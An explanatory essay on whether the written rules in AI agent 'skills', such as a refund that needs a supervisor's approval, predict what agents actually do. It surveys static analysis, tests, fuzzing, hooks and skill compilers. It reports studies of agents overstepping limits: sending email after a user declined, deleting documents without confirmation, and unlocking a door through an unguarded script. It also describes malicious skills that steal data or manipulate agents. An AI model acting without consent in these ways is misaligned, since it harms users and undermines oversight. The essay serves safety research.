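The original `refund_order` receives the amount as an argument. A type checker compares how the code uses each value with the kind of value its author has declared. If the author declares `amount` as a number, the checker flags any line of the shop's software that passes text instead. In Python, `if not get_approval(...)` treats any non-empty text as a yes, so if `get_approval` returned the word "refused", the function would pay the refund and break the rule. If the author declares that `get_approval` returns only `True` or `False`, the checker can catch this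 mistake before anyone runs the code.

A static analyzer also examines code without running it, but it can follow the order of the steps. `refund_order` calls `issue_refund` in only one place, and every path to that call requires either an amount of at most 200 dollars or approval from `get_approval`. If a programmer moved that call above the approval check, the analyzer could report the path that breaks the rule.

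A unit test runs the function on a chosen case, with stand-ins for the shop's real systems:

```python
def test_refused_refund_is_not_paid():
    with fake_shop(approval=False) as shop:
        result = refund_order("A17", 201, "faulty")
    assert result == "declined: approval refused"
    assert shop.payments == []
```

The test passes only if the supervisor's refusal stops a refund of 201 dollars. A similar test with a refund of exactly 200 dollars, which should go through, would catch the mistake of writing `>=` instead of `>`.

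A proof covers every amount at once. Suppose the function reaches `issue_refund` with an amount above 200 dollars. Then `amount > LIMIT` was true, so the function called `get_approval`. The function returns before paying if the answer is no, so the answer was yes. This holds for any order and any customer, whichever model made the call.

### What the checks leave open

No tool can determine for every program whether it follows the approval rule. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do and only some programs have it. For example, a perfect checker for the approval rule could be used to find out whether any given program that makes no payments ever finishes. Adding a line at the end that pays 500 dollars without approval would produce a program that breaks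 the rule exactly when the original finishes. The checker would therefore solve a problem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 no algorithm can solve.

It is still possible to prove things about `refund_order`, which has a handful of paths and no loops of its own. But the theorem means that an automatic analyzer must sometimes give up, miss a problem or raise a false alarm. SkillFortify, the analyzer in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), allows false alarms. If a skill contains any web address, SkillFortify infers that the skill needs network access, then compares the inferred access with what the author declared. It would make the same inference about a skill that mentions an address only as an example.

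Analyzers that look for suspicious patterns can also miss many attacks. *SkillsMetric* (Chen and Ji, 2026) tested one on 2,266 skills covering 16 types of attack. It caught 93% of the skills that stole data but only 42% of those that manipulated the agent through natural language. It caught none of the skills that used common shell commands to damage the computer, perhaps because harmless skills use the same commands.

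Tests leave out inputs that nobody thought of. For example, a failed calculation in Python can produce a special value called `nan`, short for "not a number". `nan > 200` is false, so the function would skip the approval check and send `nan` to the payment system. The tests at 200 and 201 dollars would still pass, and the type check would accept `nan` because Python counts it as a number.

The proof does not check the rest of the shop's software. It shows that the function gets approval before it requests a payment above 200 dollars, but not how much money leaves the account. The proof would still hold if `issue_refund` paid several times after timeouts, or if the agent split a large refund into two calls.

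More seriously, a property of the function doesn't constrain an agent that can issue refunds another way. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that an installed skill runs in the agent's session, with whatever files, network access and passwords the agent already has. If those include access to the payment system, the agent can issue a refund without calling `refund_order`.

*No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. A smart-home skill contained a script with two ways to operate a lock. One checked a list of protected devices and asked for confirmation, while the other sent any command straight to the device. When a user said "Unlock the front door", the agent used the second and the door opened.

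The guarded route wasn't safe either, because the script treated the confirmation prompt as passed when there was no keyboard to answer it with. Someone who read the script carefully could have found both weaknesses, but couldn't have known which route the agent would take.

A skill's list of allowed tools does not dependably close the other routes. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026), Claude Code applies the list when it authorizes tools, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, doesn't read it. A check inside the payment system would cover every route.

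### What a clear sentence tells a reviewer

Step 5 of SKILL.md requires the agent to get a supervisor's approval, and to decline and stop if the supervisor refuses. The instruction is clear, so a reviewer who reads it knows what the shop wants. But it is only indirect evidence of what the agent will do, because a model has to read the instruction and act on it, and the reviewer can't list the ways a model might come to call the payment tool.

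How well a written rule predicts an agent's behavior depends on the model. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took rules that developers had added to real skills, such as one to run a particular command, and gave agents tasks that needed them. Once shown the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action in 88% of runs and Qwen 3.5-27B in 61%. When the models had only the skill's name and description, the rates were 49% and 40%. The rule is therefore informative, but a reviewer who assumed that Qwen would follow it after seeing it would have been wrong in 39% of runs.

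Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*, go further and argue that nobody can see a skill's defects from its content alone. The agent decides whether and how to follow each instruction, so a defect becomes visible only in what the agent does. Their system, SkillMorph, runs each practice task three times and looks for actions that go with failure. Leaving aside an adjustment for earlier rounds of editing, it gives each action the score

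$$s = \frac{N^-}{\sqrt{F\,(N^- + N^+)}},$$

where $N^-$ and $N^+$ are the numbers of runs in which the action counts as evidence of failure and of success, and $F$ is the number of runs with any evidence of failure. An action that appears in all six failing runs and no others scores 1. If it also appears in 18 successful runs, it scores 0.5. The system then looks for the passages in the skill that could have led to the highest-scoring actions.

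In one example, a skill explained how to build a small server. The agent built one, tested it and stopped it with a termination signal. The server then failed the benchmark's check because it kept running after its user had disconnected. SkillMorph traced the failure to a reference file that had no incorrect sentence for a reviewer to notice but lacked a rule about disconnection.

Still, the general claim is too strong. An experienced server developer might have noticed that gap, and anyone can notice two steps that contradict each other. Ge and colleagues did not test whether experts could have found the same defects by reading. Their argument is strongest for sentences that look fine but that a particular model handles badly.

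### Searching for requests that break a skill's rules

Li, Wen and colleagues searched for such sentences in a study from May 2026. On 7 March they collected all 13,433 skills from the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. They kept the 402 that stated explicit safety rules, could change something (for example, by deleting a file or sending money), handled sensitive data and came with code to run.

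The method is a kind of fuzzing, which means testing software with many automatically varied inputs:

1. A model reads each rule, and software turns the result into a forbidden pattern of events. For "Deletes require user confirmation", the pattern is a user's request that leads to a deletion with no confirmation in between.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes ordinary requests and varies them. The user might write "Take care of file X for me" instead of asking for a deletion, or answer a request for confirmation with "My wife already said yes". Instructions to ignore the rules and other known tricks are off limits.
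3. An agent handles each request three times in a sandbox, a closed test environment, while software records its tool calls and any confirmations.
4. The software merges the three records and searches them for the forbidden pattern. Near misses guide the next variations. The search ends after 50 rounds, or after 15 without a new violation.

The search found at least one violation in 120 of the 402 skills (29.9%). The rate ranged from 19.3% to 34.7% across six subject areas and was highest for communication skills, such as those that send email.

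This figure is the share of skills for which a persistent search found a violation, not the chance that an ordinary request goes wrong. It also depends on the strength of the search. On a sample of 50 skills, the full method found violations in 17, while a version that used fixed templates to reword requests found them in eight. One bad run out of three was enough to count, and the merged record may contain combinations that never occurred in a single run. The search also applied a few general rules to every skill, so some of the violations may concern rules that the author never wrote. A skill with no recorded violations may still have some that 50 rounds of searching did not find.

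The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 rate how clear and specific each rule was. In 46 of the 120 skills with violations, it rated every rule as well written. Clear rules evidently don't always prevent violations, but without the same figure for the other 282 skills, we cannot tell whether they make violations less likely.

One skill for Google Workspace required the agent to show a plan and ask for a "yes" before sending email. The agent showed the plan, and the user replied, "I'm not going to generate that content". The agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had already agreed by supplying the subject and body. Another skill required "explicit user confirmation in interactive mode" before deleting documents. The agent decided that it wasn't in interactive mode and deleted a document without asking. A reviewer reading the second skill might have wondered what "interactive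 mode" means for an agent, but a reviewer reading the first could hardly have predicted that the agent would treat the subject and body as consent.

Li, Wen and colleagues write that no static method can predict how a model will interpret such a rule. But a reviewer could have found many of the problems behind the violations by reading the skills. Some rules depended on scripts that didn't exist, some contradicted each other, and some covered one command but not another that did the same thing. In 10 skills, the safety rules came so late in the file that the agent had already acted on an earlier instruction. Finding one of these problems would tell a reviewer that the agent might break a rule, but not how often it would.

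### Predicting a trait from an edit

Reviewers often have to judge a change to a skill rather than a whole skill. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (June 2026), Leshin, Shah and Timmis tried to automate this judgment for one trait, the tendency to seek sensitive data such as passwords.

They took 63 public skills and created edited versions that clearly raised or lowered the trait. For five skills they made one of each, which gave 68 pairs. An embedding model turned both versions of each skill into lists of numbers, $e_{\text{before}}$ and $e_{\text{after}}$, scaled to length 1. The score for an edit is

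$$\text{score} = w \cdot \frac{e_{\text{after}} - e_{\text{before}}}{\lVert e_{\text{after}} - e_{\text{before}} \rVert} + b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ come from fitting the scores to labels between −1 (much less data-seeking) and +1 (much more). The division removes the size of the change and keeps only its direction.

The researchers tested the method by predicting each pair with a model fitted to the other 67. The prediction had the right sign for 62 of the 68 pairs (91.2%). The rank correlation between predictions and labels was 0.82, where 1 would mean that both ranked the edits in the same order.

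The labels came from reading the text. The researchers labeled some pairs themselves, then checked and corrected Claude Opus 4.6's labels for the rest. They did not run an agent with the two versions to see whether it asked for more passwords. The 91.2% therefore measures how well the score predicts a reader's judgment of an edit rather than the agent's behavior.

Reading was also the better method on these pairs. GPT-5.4 got the sign right for all 68, while a set of fixed word patterns got 63.2% right. The perfect score suggests that the edits were easy to judge, as expected for edits written to clearly raise or lower the trait. The embedding score is cheaper and gives the same answer every time, so it may help decide which edits a person should look at. To predict behavior, it would need labels from agent runs before and after each edit.

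### Changing a branch and changing a sentence

If the shop raises its limit from 200 to 300 dollars, a programmer changes one number in `refund_order`, and only calls for more than 200 and at most 300 dollars behave differently. A new version of `days_since` has wider effects, since it affects every function that calls it, but software can list those functions. *SYNAPSE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle programmers use to decide which tests to repeat: if nothing else has changed, a test that never runs the edited code behaves as before.

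Written skills offer no such guarantee, because the model reads the edited sentence along with all the others. Li, Chen and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol edit a skill for answering questions about scanned documents. The model had information on which answers were wrong and wrote each edit to correct some of them. Of 37 edits, 18 corrected none of the answers they targeted. Another edit, meant to stop the agent from giving a page number as "2 OF 2" instead of "2", corrected three answers but made six correct answers wrong.

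An edit can also change behavior unrelated to its subject. One edit added a sentence instructing the agent to keep a unit or currency symbol printed as part of a value. Before the edit, the agent had answered a question about a receipt correctly and had not reported using the edited instruction. Afterward, it added a comma after "Pounds" and the answer was marked wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues compared single runs, so some of these changes could be due to chance. An agent's report of which instructions it used may also be inaccurate.

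Wang, Zhao and colleagues provide the best measurements of the average size of such effects. They used the histories of 3,159 skills to build requests that needed a rule a developer had added or deleted, then compared the old and new versions of the skills.

| Change to the skill | Average effect on following the rule |
|---|---|
| Rule added, single answers from 16 models | +41 percentage points |
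| Rule added, four agents working in a sandbox | +23 points |
| Rule deleted, single answers from eight models | −27 to −33 points |
| Only prose or examples changed, effect on an existing rule | +1.7 points |

The first three rows show that edits to rules usually change behavior in the intended direction. The last row, from 154 requests to four small models, is evidence against large side effects. Adding unrelated text as long as the revision had no detectable effect. New rules did spill over somewhat, since models used a new command or path 2 to 6 points more often on requests that didn't need it.

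These averages don't rule out large effects on particular requests, because gains and losses can cancel out. Ge and colleagues found that after SkillMorph's edits, agents succeeded more often on 126 of 490 tasks and less often on nine. With four other editing methods, agents did worse on 26 to 49 tasks, depending on the method. Each task had only three runs with each version, so some of these changes are due to chance, but the differences between methods suggest that careful editing causes fewer losses.

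Rewording a procedure without changing its meaning may matter less. On logic problems in *Skill Use or Skill Theater* (2026), a skill raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 17 percentage points. A paraphrase raised it by 14, and a different procedure under the same name by only 1. But a version labeled "misleading" still raised it by 15, so it isn't clear which part of the procedure helped. The skill also did not improve the accuracy of the other two models, so there was little effect for a paraphrase to preserve.

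Edits to a skill's description also need care, because *The Regression Tax* (2026) warns that a description can change behavior even when the agent never opens the skill.

After editing prose, it is therefore safest to repeat all the tests. *SkillFocus* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this even when an edit targets a single ability, and keeps the edit only if the average score rises on both of its sets of tasks. An edit that breaks some tasks can still pass if it fixes more. For the refund skill, the shop could also reject any edit after which the agent pays 201 dollars without approval in even one test.

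## Packages that mix instructions with scripts, and prose compiled into programs

The shop can avoid some of this retesting by moving the approval rule out of SKILL.md and into a script in the same folder. In such a mixed package, the script could be the version of `refund_order` that takes the amount from the order, and the instructions could shrink to three steps:

```markdown
1. Find out which order the customer means and why they
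   want a refund. If either is unclear, ask.
2. Run exactly this command:
   `python scripts/refund_order.py ORDER_ID "REASON"`
   Do not edit the script or write your own version.
3. Tell the customer what the script returned.
```

The instructions for talking with the customer stay in prose, and the steps the shop has settled in advance are in code. As long as the agent runs the script unchanged, no refund above 200 dollars goes out without approval. But step 2 is still a sentence that a model has to follow. The agent might treat the script as an example and call the payment software itself, or it might copy the script and edit the copy. In either case, the approval check runs only if the model includes it.

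So the formula for a code skill needs one more factor, the chance that an agent that has opened the package runs the script as written:

$$P(\text{invoke}) \times P(\text{run}) \times P(\text{arguments}) \times P(\text{program}) \times P(\text{reading}).$$

With the earlier illustrative numbers, everything went as expected 81% of the time for the code skill. If the agent runs the script unchanged in 90% of cases, that falls to 73%, barely above the 71% for the purely written skill. (This is slightly pessimistic, since an agent that writes its own version may still do what the reader expected.)

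### Running, reading and rewriting a script

Anthropic's original post on the format describes scripts as tools that Claude can run "at its discretion" and adds that code can also serve as documentation, so skill authors have to make clear which use they intend. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* suggests "Run `analyze_form.py`" for a script that Claude should execute and "See `analyze_form.py`" for one it should read. The choice of verb matters a lot for predicting the agent, because a model told to "see" a script may write its own code.

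The same guide advises authors to give Claude less freedom where a task breaks easily. For a code review, where many approaches work, it recommends general instructions in text. For a report with a preferred layout, it suggests a template that Claude can customize. For a database migration, where the steps must happen in one exact order, it recommends a specific script with few or no parameters. Its sample instruction for the migration tells Claude not to change the command or add options. Refunds belong in the same category as the migration. The guide gives no figures on how often Claude follows such strict instructions.

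It also recommends ready-made scripts for jobs that Claude could program itself, because they are more reliable than newly generated code and work the same way each time. In an example from Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026), Claude kept writing the same script to apply the company's styling to slides, so the developers asked it to save the script as a tool. The post lists a model's ability to modify code as an advantage. This is probably true for slides, where an unusual layout might need a small change, but a shop would not want an agent to modify its approval check.

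Some skills supply code that the agent is meant to rewrite. *From Registry to Repository* (2026), a study of how people write skills, found that 76% of skills explain how to use a tool or script, while 32% supply code or settings for the agent to put into the user's project. One skill can do both. Someone who reads a skill of the second kind should expect to find its code in the result, with changes. Agents can also reuse code from a library of working programs. The robot agents that Chen, Zhu and colleagues studied copied a skill's scripts into their own workflows when they could see the source, and otherwise named the script for the software to run.

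An agent can also ignore a bundled tool. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tested packages for building agents in a company's own programming language. Two versions came with a language server, a program that finds errors in code as someone writes it. Agents didn't use it on any of the 100 tasks, and checked their work with the benchmark's compile script instead. Predicting from the folder's contents that they would use the language server would have been wrong on every task.

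Scripts can constrain an agent even when the main work needs judgment. Suppose Claude has to update 50 fields in a PDF form from a spreadsheet. Anthropic's guide recommends that Claude first write the planned changes to a file. One script then checks the file for errors, such as fields that don't exist, and another applies the changes. A reader can't predict what values Claude will choose, but can rule out the mistakes the first script checks for, as long as Claude runs it. An author could remove that condition by putting the check inside the script that applies the changes.

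Some of the guide's other advice suits refunds less well. It recommends handling errors inside the script instead of leaving them to Claude. In its example, a script that can't find a file creates an empty one, prints a message saying so, and continues. This makes the next step predictable, but a refund script that treated a missing list of earlier refunds as empty could pay a customer twice.

### Layers in GENESIS

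In *GENESIS*, Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues (2026) describe a system whose agents write software for mobile networks and test it on real radios. They treat the body of a SKILL.md file as guidance, and accept that an agent may skip steps, reorder them or improvise. Where that would be unacceptable, the file instructs the agent to run a script with arguments in a set form. The prose and the script can change separately, so the script stays the same even if a model gets worse at following the prose.

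Only the scripts in a skill are deterministic, although the paper's overview calls skills themselves deterministic procedures. The agent still has to reach the line that mentions the script and then run the script. For actions that could damage equipment or disrupt a network, GENESIS therefore has a third layer made of hooks, which are commands that the harness runs when a certain event occurs. A hook that runs before every tool call can inspect the call and block it. The shop could use one to reject any command that contacts the payment system, except the refund script. The hook would enforce the last line of step 2 even if the model didn't follow it.

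However, hooks tie the package to its harness. Aghayev and colleagues call them the least portable of their layers, because harnesses offer different events and different ways for a hook to block an action. Claude Code offers 29 events, and GENESIS uses five of them. A reader who finds a rule in a hook has to check that the agent's harness supports that hook.

GENESIS produced a working implementation of two network features in every trial, while Claude Code with Opus 4.7 failed at every attempt. This is weak evidence about the effect of the layers, because GENESIS also had specialized agents, a large store of technical standards and automated access to test equipment. The researchers also didn't report how often agents skipped a written step.

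### Tested scripts in a scientific library

When an agent runs a script unchanged, the result depends on the quality of the script, so its author needs to test it. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a public library that enforces this testing to some extent. The August 2026 version has 163 research skills in fields from genomics to medical imaging. Of these, 105 have a `scripts/` directory, with 651 files in all: 527 Python files, two shell scripts and 122 supporting files that aren't programs.

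According to the library's guide for contributors, scripts spare the agent from writing fragile or repetitive logic. If a skill contains only documentation, the agent has to write the code itself, and the result is only as reliable as that code. The guide requires a test suite for every skill with scripts, and all 105 such skills have one.

The rule is weaker than it sounds, partly because only 20 of the 105 suites can run automatically when someone proposes a change to the library. The other 85 need scientific software or equipment that the hosted test machine lacks. Maintainers are supposed to run those before each release, but the library's files don't record whether they did. A suite may also miss some paths through a script, as Voyager's single successful run did with the planks program.

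Even a thorough test suite would check only the script, not the agent. Kassis and colleagues say they haven't measured whether agents follow the skills' steps or whether the skills improve scientific work.

The library also contains rules that would be hard to turn into a script. One skill includes the warning that an experiment on three mice, with 100 cells from each, has a sample size of 3, not 300. A script can run the right statistical test on whatever sample size it receives, but the agent still has to notice that the researcher's 300 rows of data come from three animals.

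### When the instructions and the script disagree

A mixed package can state the same rule in two places, and someone may update one but not the other. Suppose SKILL.md requires approval for refunds above 200 dollars. The shop raises the limit to 300 in the script but forgets to update SKILL.md, and a customer then returns a 250-dollar grinder. If the agent runs the script, it refunds the grinder without approval, which would surprise someone who had read only SKILL.md. An agent that has read both files might ask a supervisor first, run the script as it is, or mistakenly change the script's limit back to 200. A person who has read both files knows what the script will do, but not which of these the agent will choose.

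*SkillConsist* (2026) gives a definition that helps to find such conflicts. It separates a skill's declared behavior, which is what the package claims to do, from its implemented behavior. Each piece of behavior becomes a record

$$K = \langle C, O, R, E \rangle,$$

where $C$ is the condition, $O$ the affected object, $R$ the effect and $E$ the place in the package where it appears. Two records can contradict each other only if they belong to the same function of the skill and describe the same operation on the same object. For the grinder, the object and the effect agree, but one condition is "above 200 dollars" and the other "above 300".

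Such conflicts are easy to find in public skills. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) analyzes 1,182 of them, all confirmed by hand, in 575 skills. The researchers then ran agents on inconsistent skills and tracked what happened after a model saw the conflict. Outcomes differed between models because the models responded differently to the conflicting text, not because some missed it. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues, who list ambiguity where prose meets code, and inconsistent interpretation of it, as the main weaknesses of mixed packages.

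Maintenance is one source of these conflicts, since a programmer who renames a script's parameter breaks every command in SKILL.md that uses the old name. *SkillScriptBench* (2026) tests whether models can maintain such packages. A model revising a script must preserve the script's public interface and any behavior unrelated to the request, and must make either all of the planned edits or none. A simpler precaution for the refund package is to state each rule only once. SKILL.md could omit the limit and state only that the script determines whether a refund needs approval.

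### How SIGIL compiles a written skill

Writing scripts by hand takes a programmer, and most skills are prose. Skill compilation means translating a written skill into a program that enforces its steps and calls the model only for judgments. The program controls the whole procedure, so the agent no longer has to decide at each step whether to run the next script. *SIGIL* describes a compiler that does this in four stages:

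1. A model reads SKILL.md and its supporting files and lists the requirements. For each one, it records the passage it came from, the conditions under which it applies, and whether the behavior is required, optional or prohibited. A model acting as critic then looks for omissions.
2. The model arranges the requirements in a graph. Each node is one of 13 kinds of instruction. `OBSERVE`, for example, gets a value from an outside source, `SELECT` has a model choose from a fixed set of answers, and `ACT` does something with an outside effect. The graph is typed, which means that every value passed between nodes has a declared kind.
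3. The compiler validates the graph. Software can check that the types match and that every reference leads somewhere. A model has to judge whether the graph means the same as the original text. If errors remain after a set number of repairs, compilation fails.
4. Fixed rules translate the graph into Jac, a programming language with built-in model calls. No model takes part in this stage.

The paper works through a public skill for complying with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. In the example, a clinic wants to add visit summaries written by an outside company's AI. The skill requires the agent to determine whether the data contains protected health information. If it does, the clinic needs a contract called a business associate agreement with that company before sending anything.

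No program comes with the skill for recognizing protected information, so this becomes a `SELECT` node. The model reads the data and must answer either "protected" or "not protected". If the clinic has a register of its agreements, an `OBSERVE` node looks up the company there. The program then branches:

$$\text{BRANCH}(\text{agreement}) \rightarrow \begin{cases} \text{ACT: send the data} & \text{if the agreement is valid,} \\ \text{RETURN: blocked} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

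If the model has marked data as protected, the program cannot send it without a valid agreement. But a model following SKILL.md could identify the data as protected and still send it before checking for an agreement.

The model can still be wrong about the data. Suppose it overlooks protected information in a fraction $m$ of cases, and that with SKILL.md it also skips the check in a fraction $s$ of the cases it recognized. When protected data is about to go to a company without an agreement, the chance that it gets out is

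$$\text{Written: } m + (1-m)s \qquad \text{Compiled: } m.$$

If $m$ is 3% and $s$ is 10%, both invented for illustration, compilation reduces the chance from 12.7% to 3%. It cannot reduce the chance further, because summaries that the model wrongly marks as "not protected" never reach the check.

Some parts of a skill have no fixed steps. The HIPAA skill, for example, requires a healthcare reviewer if the summaries will influence clinical decisions. SIGIL gives such a task to an agent through a `DELEGATE` node. The program determines when the review starts and leaves the agent to decide how to conduct it.

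The eight steps of the refund skill would probably compile like this:

| Step | Instruction | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the order | `OBSERVE` | The shop's records |
| Confirm the customer's identity | `SELECT`, unless the shop has software for it | The model |
| Check the date and the amount | `COMPUTE` and `BRANCH` | The program |
| Get approval | `OBSERVE` and `BRANCH` | The supervisor |
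| Issue the refund and log it | `ACT` | The payment system and the log |
| Notify the customer | `GENERATE` and `ACT` | The model, for the wording |

Compilation also settles questions the text left open, such as whether the 200-dollar limit includes delivery. The compiler's model picks an answer once, and every later run uses it. A wrong answer therefore applies to everyone, but the shop can find it in the program before the first refund. The graph helps because it links each requirement to the sentence it came from.

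For the same reason, a person who wants to predict the agent should read the compiled program instead of SKILL.md. The researchers compiled each skill only once with each model, so they did not measure how much the program changes when the same model compiles the same file again.

### The adherence test

The researchers tested SIGIL on 11 public skills for compliance and clinical work, where following the procedure is part of doing the job correctly. Each skill had three tasks, and they ran each of the 33 tasks three times with each of four models: Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. In one condition, an agent received the original SKILL.md, while in the other, the model answered questions from the compiled program.

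GPT-5 drafted a list of each skill's requirements for scoring the runs, separately from the compiler, and experts in the subject corrected the lists against the skills. A run's adherence score is the share of applicable requirements that it satisfied. Doing steps in the wrong order can lower the score by more than one requirement, because every requirement attached to that order fails. If an agent pays out 500 dollars before getting approval and does everything else correctly, it can fail both the approval and payment requirements. With eight applicable requirements, it would score 75%.

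Average adherence with SKILL.md ranged from 26.2% to 54.0%, depending on the model. With programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, it was 100% for all four models. With programs compiled by GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 96.4–100%. Opus 5 improved even when it ran programs it had compiled itself, so the benefit doesn't come only from a strong model compiling programs for a weaker one.

Improving the instructions achieved much less. The researchers tested GEPA, which revises instructions using feedback from earlier runs. They gave it 45 trials and feedback on which requirements each run had broken, and had it optimize the adherence score directly. With GPT-4o, adherence rose from 32.6% to 37.2%. SkVM, which adapts a skill's text to a particular model and harness, scored 31.7%. The GEPA result is good evidence that rewording alone couldn't make GPT-4o follow these procedures, though a newer model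 might respond better. The comparison with SkVM is less fair, because GPT-4.1 adapted the skills for SkVM while the much stronger Opus 5 compiled them for SIGIL.

Compiled programs also made each model call four to six times shorter, since the model received only what it needed for one step. Total token use, excluding compilation, fell by 21–45% for three of the models. Llama used 2.13 times as many tokens as it had with SKILL.md, when it had often stopped before the end of the procedure and so used few tokens.

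### Doubts about the 100%

GPT-5 judged every requirement in every run, and it could see the compiled program as well as the record of the run. The scoring rules give no automatic credit for a check built into the program, but seeing one may still make GPT-5 more likely to rate the run as correct. Runs with SKILL.md had no such code. The paper describes expert review of the requirements but no expert review of GPT-5's verdicts.

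The 100% score is itself another reason for doubt. The scoring rules count a wrong judgment as a failure, even if the program asked for it at the right moment, so GPT-5 must have found no wrong judgment in 99 runs by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. If Llama made only one judgment per run and was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, the chance of a perfect record would be $0.97^{99} \approx 0.05$. The questions may have been easy once the program had narrowed them down. The judge may also have been lenient, or no better than Llama at telling what the right answer was.

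The researchers also checked how much of each skill the compiler had built into the program's structure. For programs compiled by Opus 5, the structure covered 83.7% of the mandatory requirements on average. The rest survived only as instructions to a model, which the model could ignore. The 83.7% includes steps where the program merely forces a model call, so it overstates how much of the behavior is fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol built in 72.3% and lost 2.5% of the requirements altogether. (GPT-5 was the judge here too.)

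These shares allow a rough check on the main result. Suppose that models satisfy every requirement in the structure and follow the remaining 16.3% no better than they follow SKILL.md. Adherence would then be

$$0.837 + 0.163 \times 0.262 \approx 0.88$$

for the weakest model and about 0.92 for the strongest. This assumes that the model's judgments are right, but it suggests that most of the improvement would survive a stricter judge. A program that calls the approval step every time really does fix the problem of agents that skip it.

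Full adherence also wouldn't guarantee a correct outcome. An agent can ask all the right questions in the right order and get a wrong answer to one of them, as with the overlooked health information. If the skill itself contains a mistake, such as a 30-day window where the law requires 60, a faithfully compiled program will enforce it.

The 11 skills are not typical, either. The researchers picked skills with enough guidance to carry out from start to finish, and a skill made up of loose advice gives a compiler much less to compile. On SkillsBench, a broader test, compiled skills raised the average share of automatic checks passed by 20.8 percentage points for Opus 5, 35.7 for GPT-4o, 34.1 for Llama and 3.5 for GLM-5.2. This measure gives partial credit, so it isn't comparable with the success rates reported earlier.

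On SkillsBench, an agent also had to choose the compiled programs and supply their inputs. Opus 5 handed whole procedures to the programs, whereas GPT-4o and GLM-5.2 sometimes called the procedures piece by piece. Someone reading a compiled program therefore still could not be sure whether the agent would use it or with what arguments.

### Graphs that the agent still reads

A compiler can also produce a skill that the agent is free to depart from. *AIP* (Blumenfeld and Webber, 2026) turns a written skill into a graph of steps with typed inputs and outputs. Some steps have a script, and others have a prose description for the model to interpret. The graph looks a lot like SIGIL's, but nothing forces the agent to follow it. The agent reads it as it would any other SKILL.md file.

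Blumenfeld and Webber had Claude Opus 4.7 convert the skills for 27 SkillsBench tasks and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each task. They measured task success but not adherence. The pass rate rose from 53.3% with the original skills to 67.4%. The average score rose on 12 tasks and fell on two, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.011$). But Opus also wrote new scripts during the conversion, and they acknowledge that the gain may come from those scripts rather than the graph.

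In one of their early failures, the compiler made a mistake in the script for a skill that writes job offers. The skill had to fill in a template with an optional passage about relocation. The script looked for a field called `RELOCATION`, but the template called it `RELOCATION_PACKAGE`, so all five runs failed in the same way. Someone who compared the script with the template could have predicted all five failures. An agent traced the failure to the script, the developers changed the compiler's instructions, and all five runs passed after recompilation.

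### SkVM's conversion of repeated code

SkVM converts much less of a skill into code, and waits for evidence before it does so. It mainly rewrites the skill's text to suit a particular model and harness, after measuring them on 26 basic abilities. For example, if a model has trouble with relative file paths, SkVM puts absolute paths in the instructions. This can help the agent, but someone who reads the author's file is no longer reading what the agent sees.

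The conversion into code is based on Chen, Xia and colleagues' observation that 75% of the skills they classified contain code fragments whose structure stays the same from one use to the next. A weather skill, for example, might always use the same command with a different city. Normally the model writes that command again every time. SkVM prepares a template for it in advance, along with a pattern to check the model's code against. After several matches in a row, SkVM turns the template into a function. From then on, the software fills in the city and runs the function without calling the model. If the function fails, the model takes over again.

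On a PDF extraction task, this cut the time from 10–15 seconds to 0.2–0.6 seconds, a 19- to 50-fold improvement. A function for current weather also passed the test. For weather forecasts, the model's code kept departing from the expected pattern, so SkVM left all eight requests to the model. This caution is sensible because a function based on the wrong pattern would repeat the same mistake quickly.

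What an agent does with a skill under SkVM thus depends on the skill's history. The model may at first write the code for a PDF, a fixed function may later take over, and after an error the model may write the code again. To predict the next run, a person would have to know which fragments SkVM has converted so far.

SkVM also leaves the order of the steps to the model. In the refund skill, it might convert the command that looks up an order, or the one that issues a payment, because these look the same for every customer. The model would still decide whether to ask a supervisor between those two steps. SIGIL would build that approval step into the program, where a reader could find it before any refund was issued.
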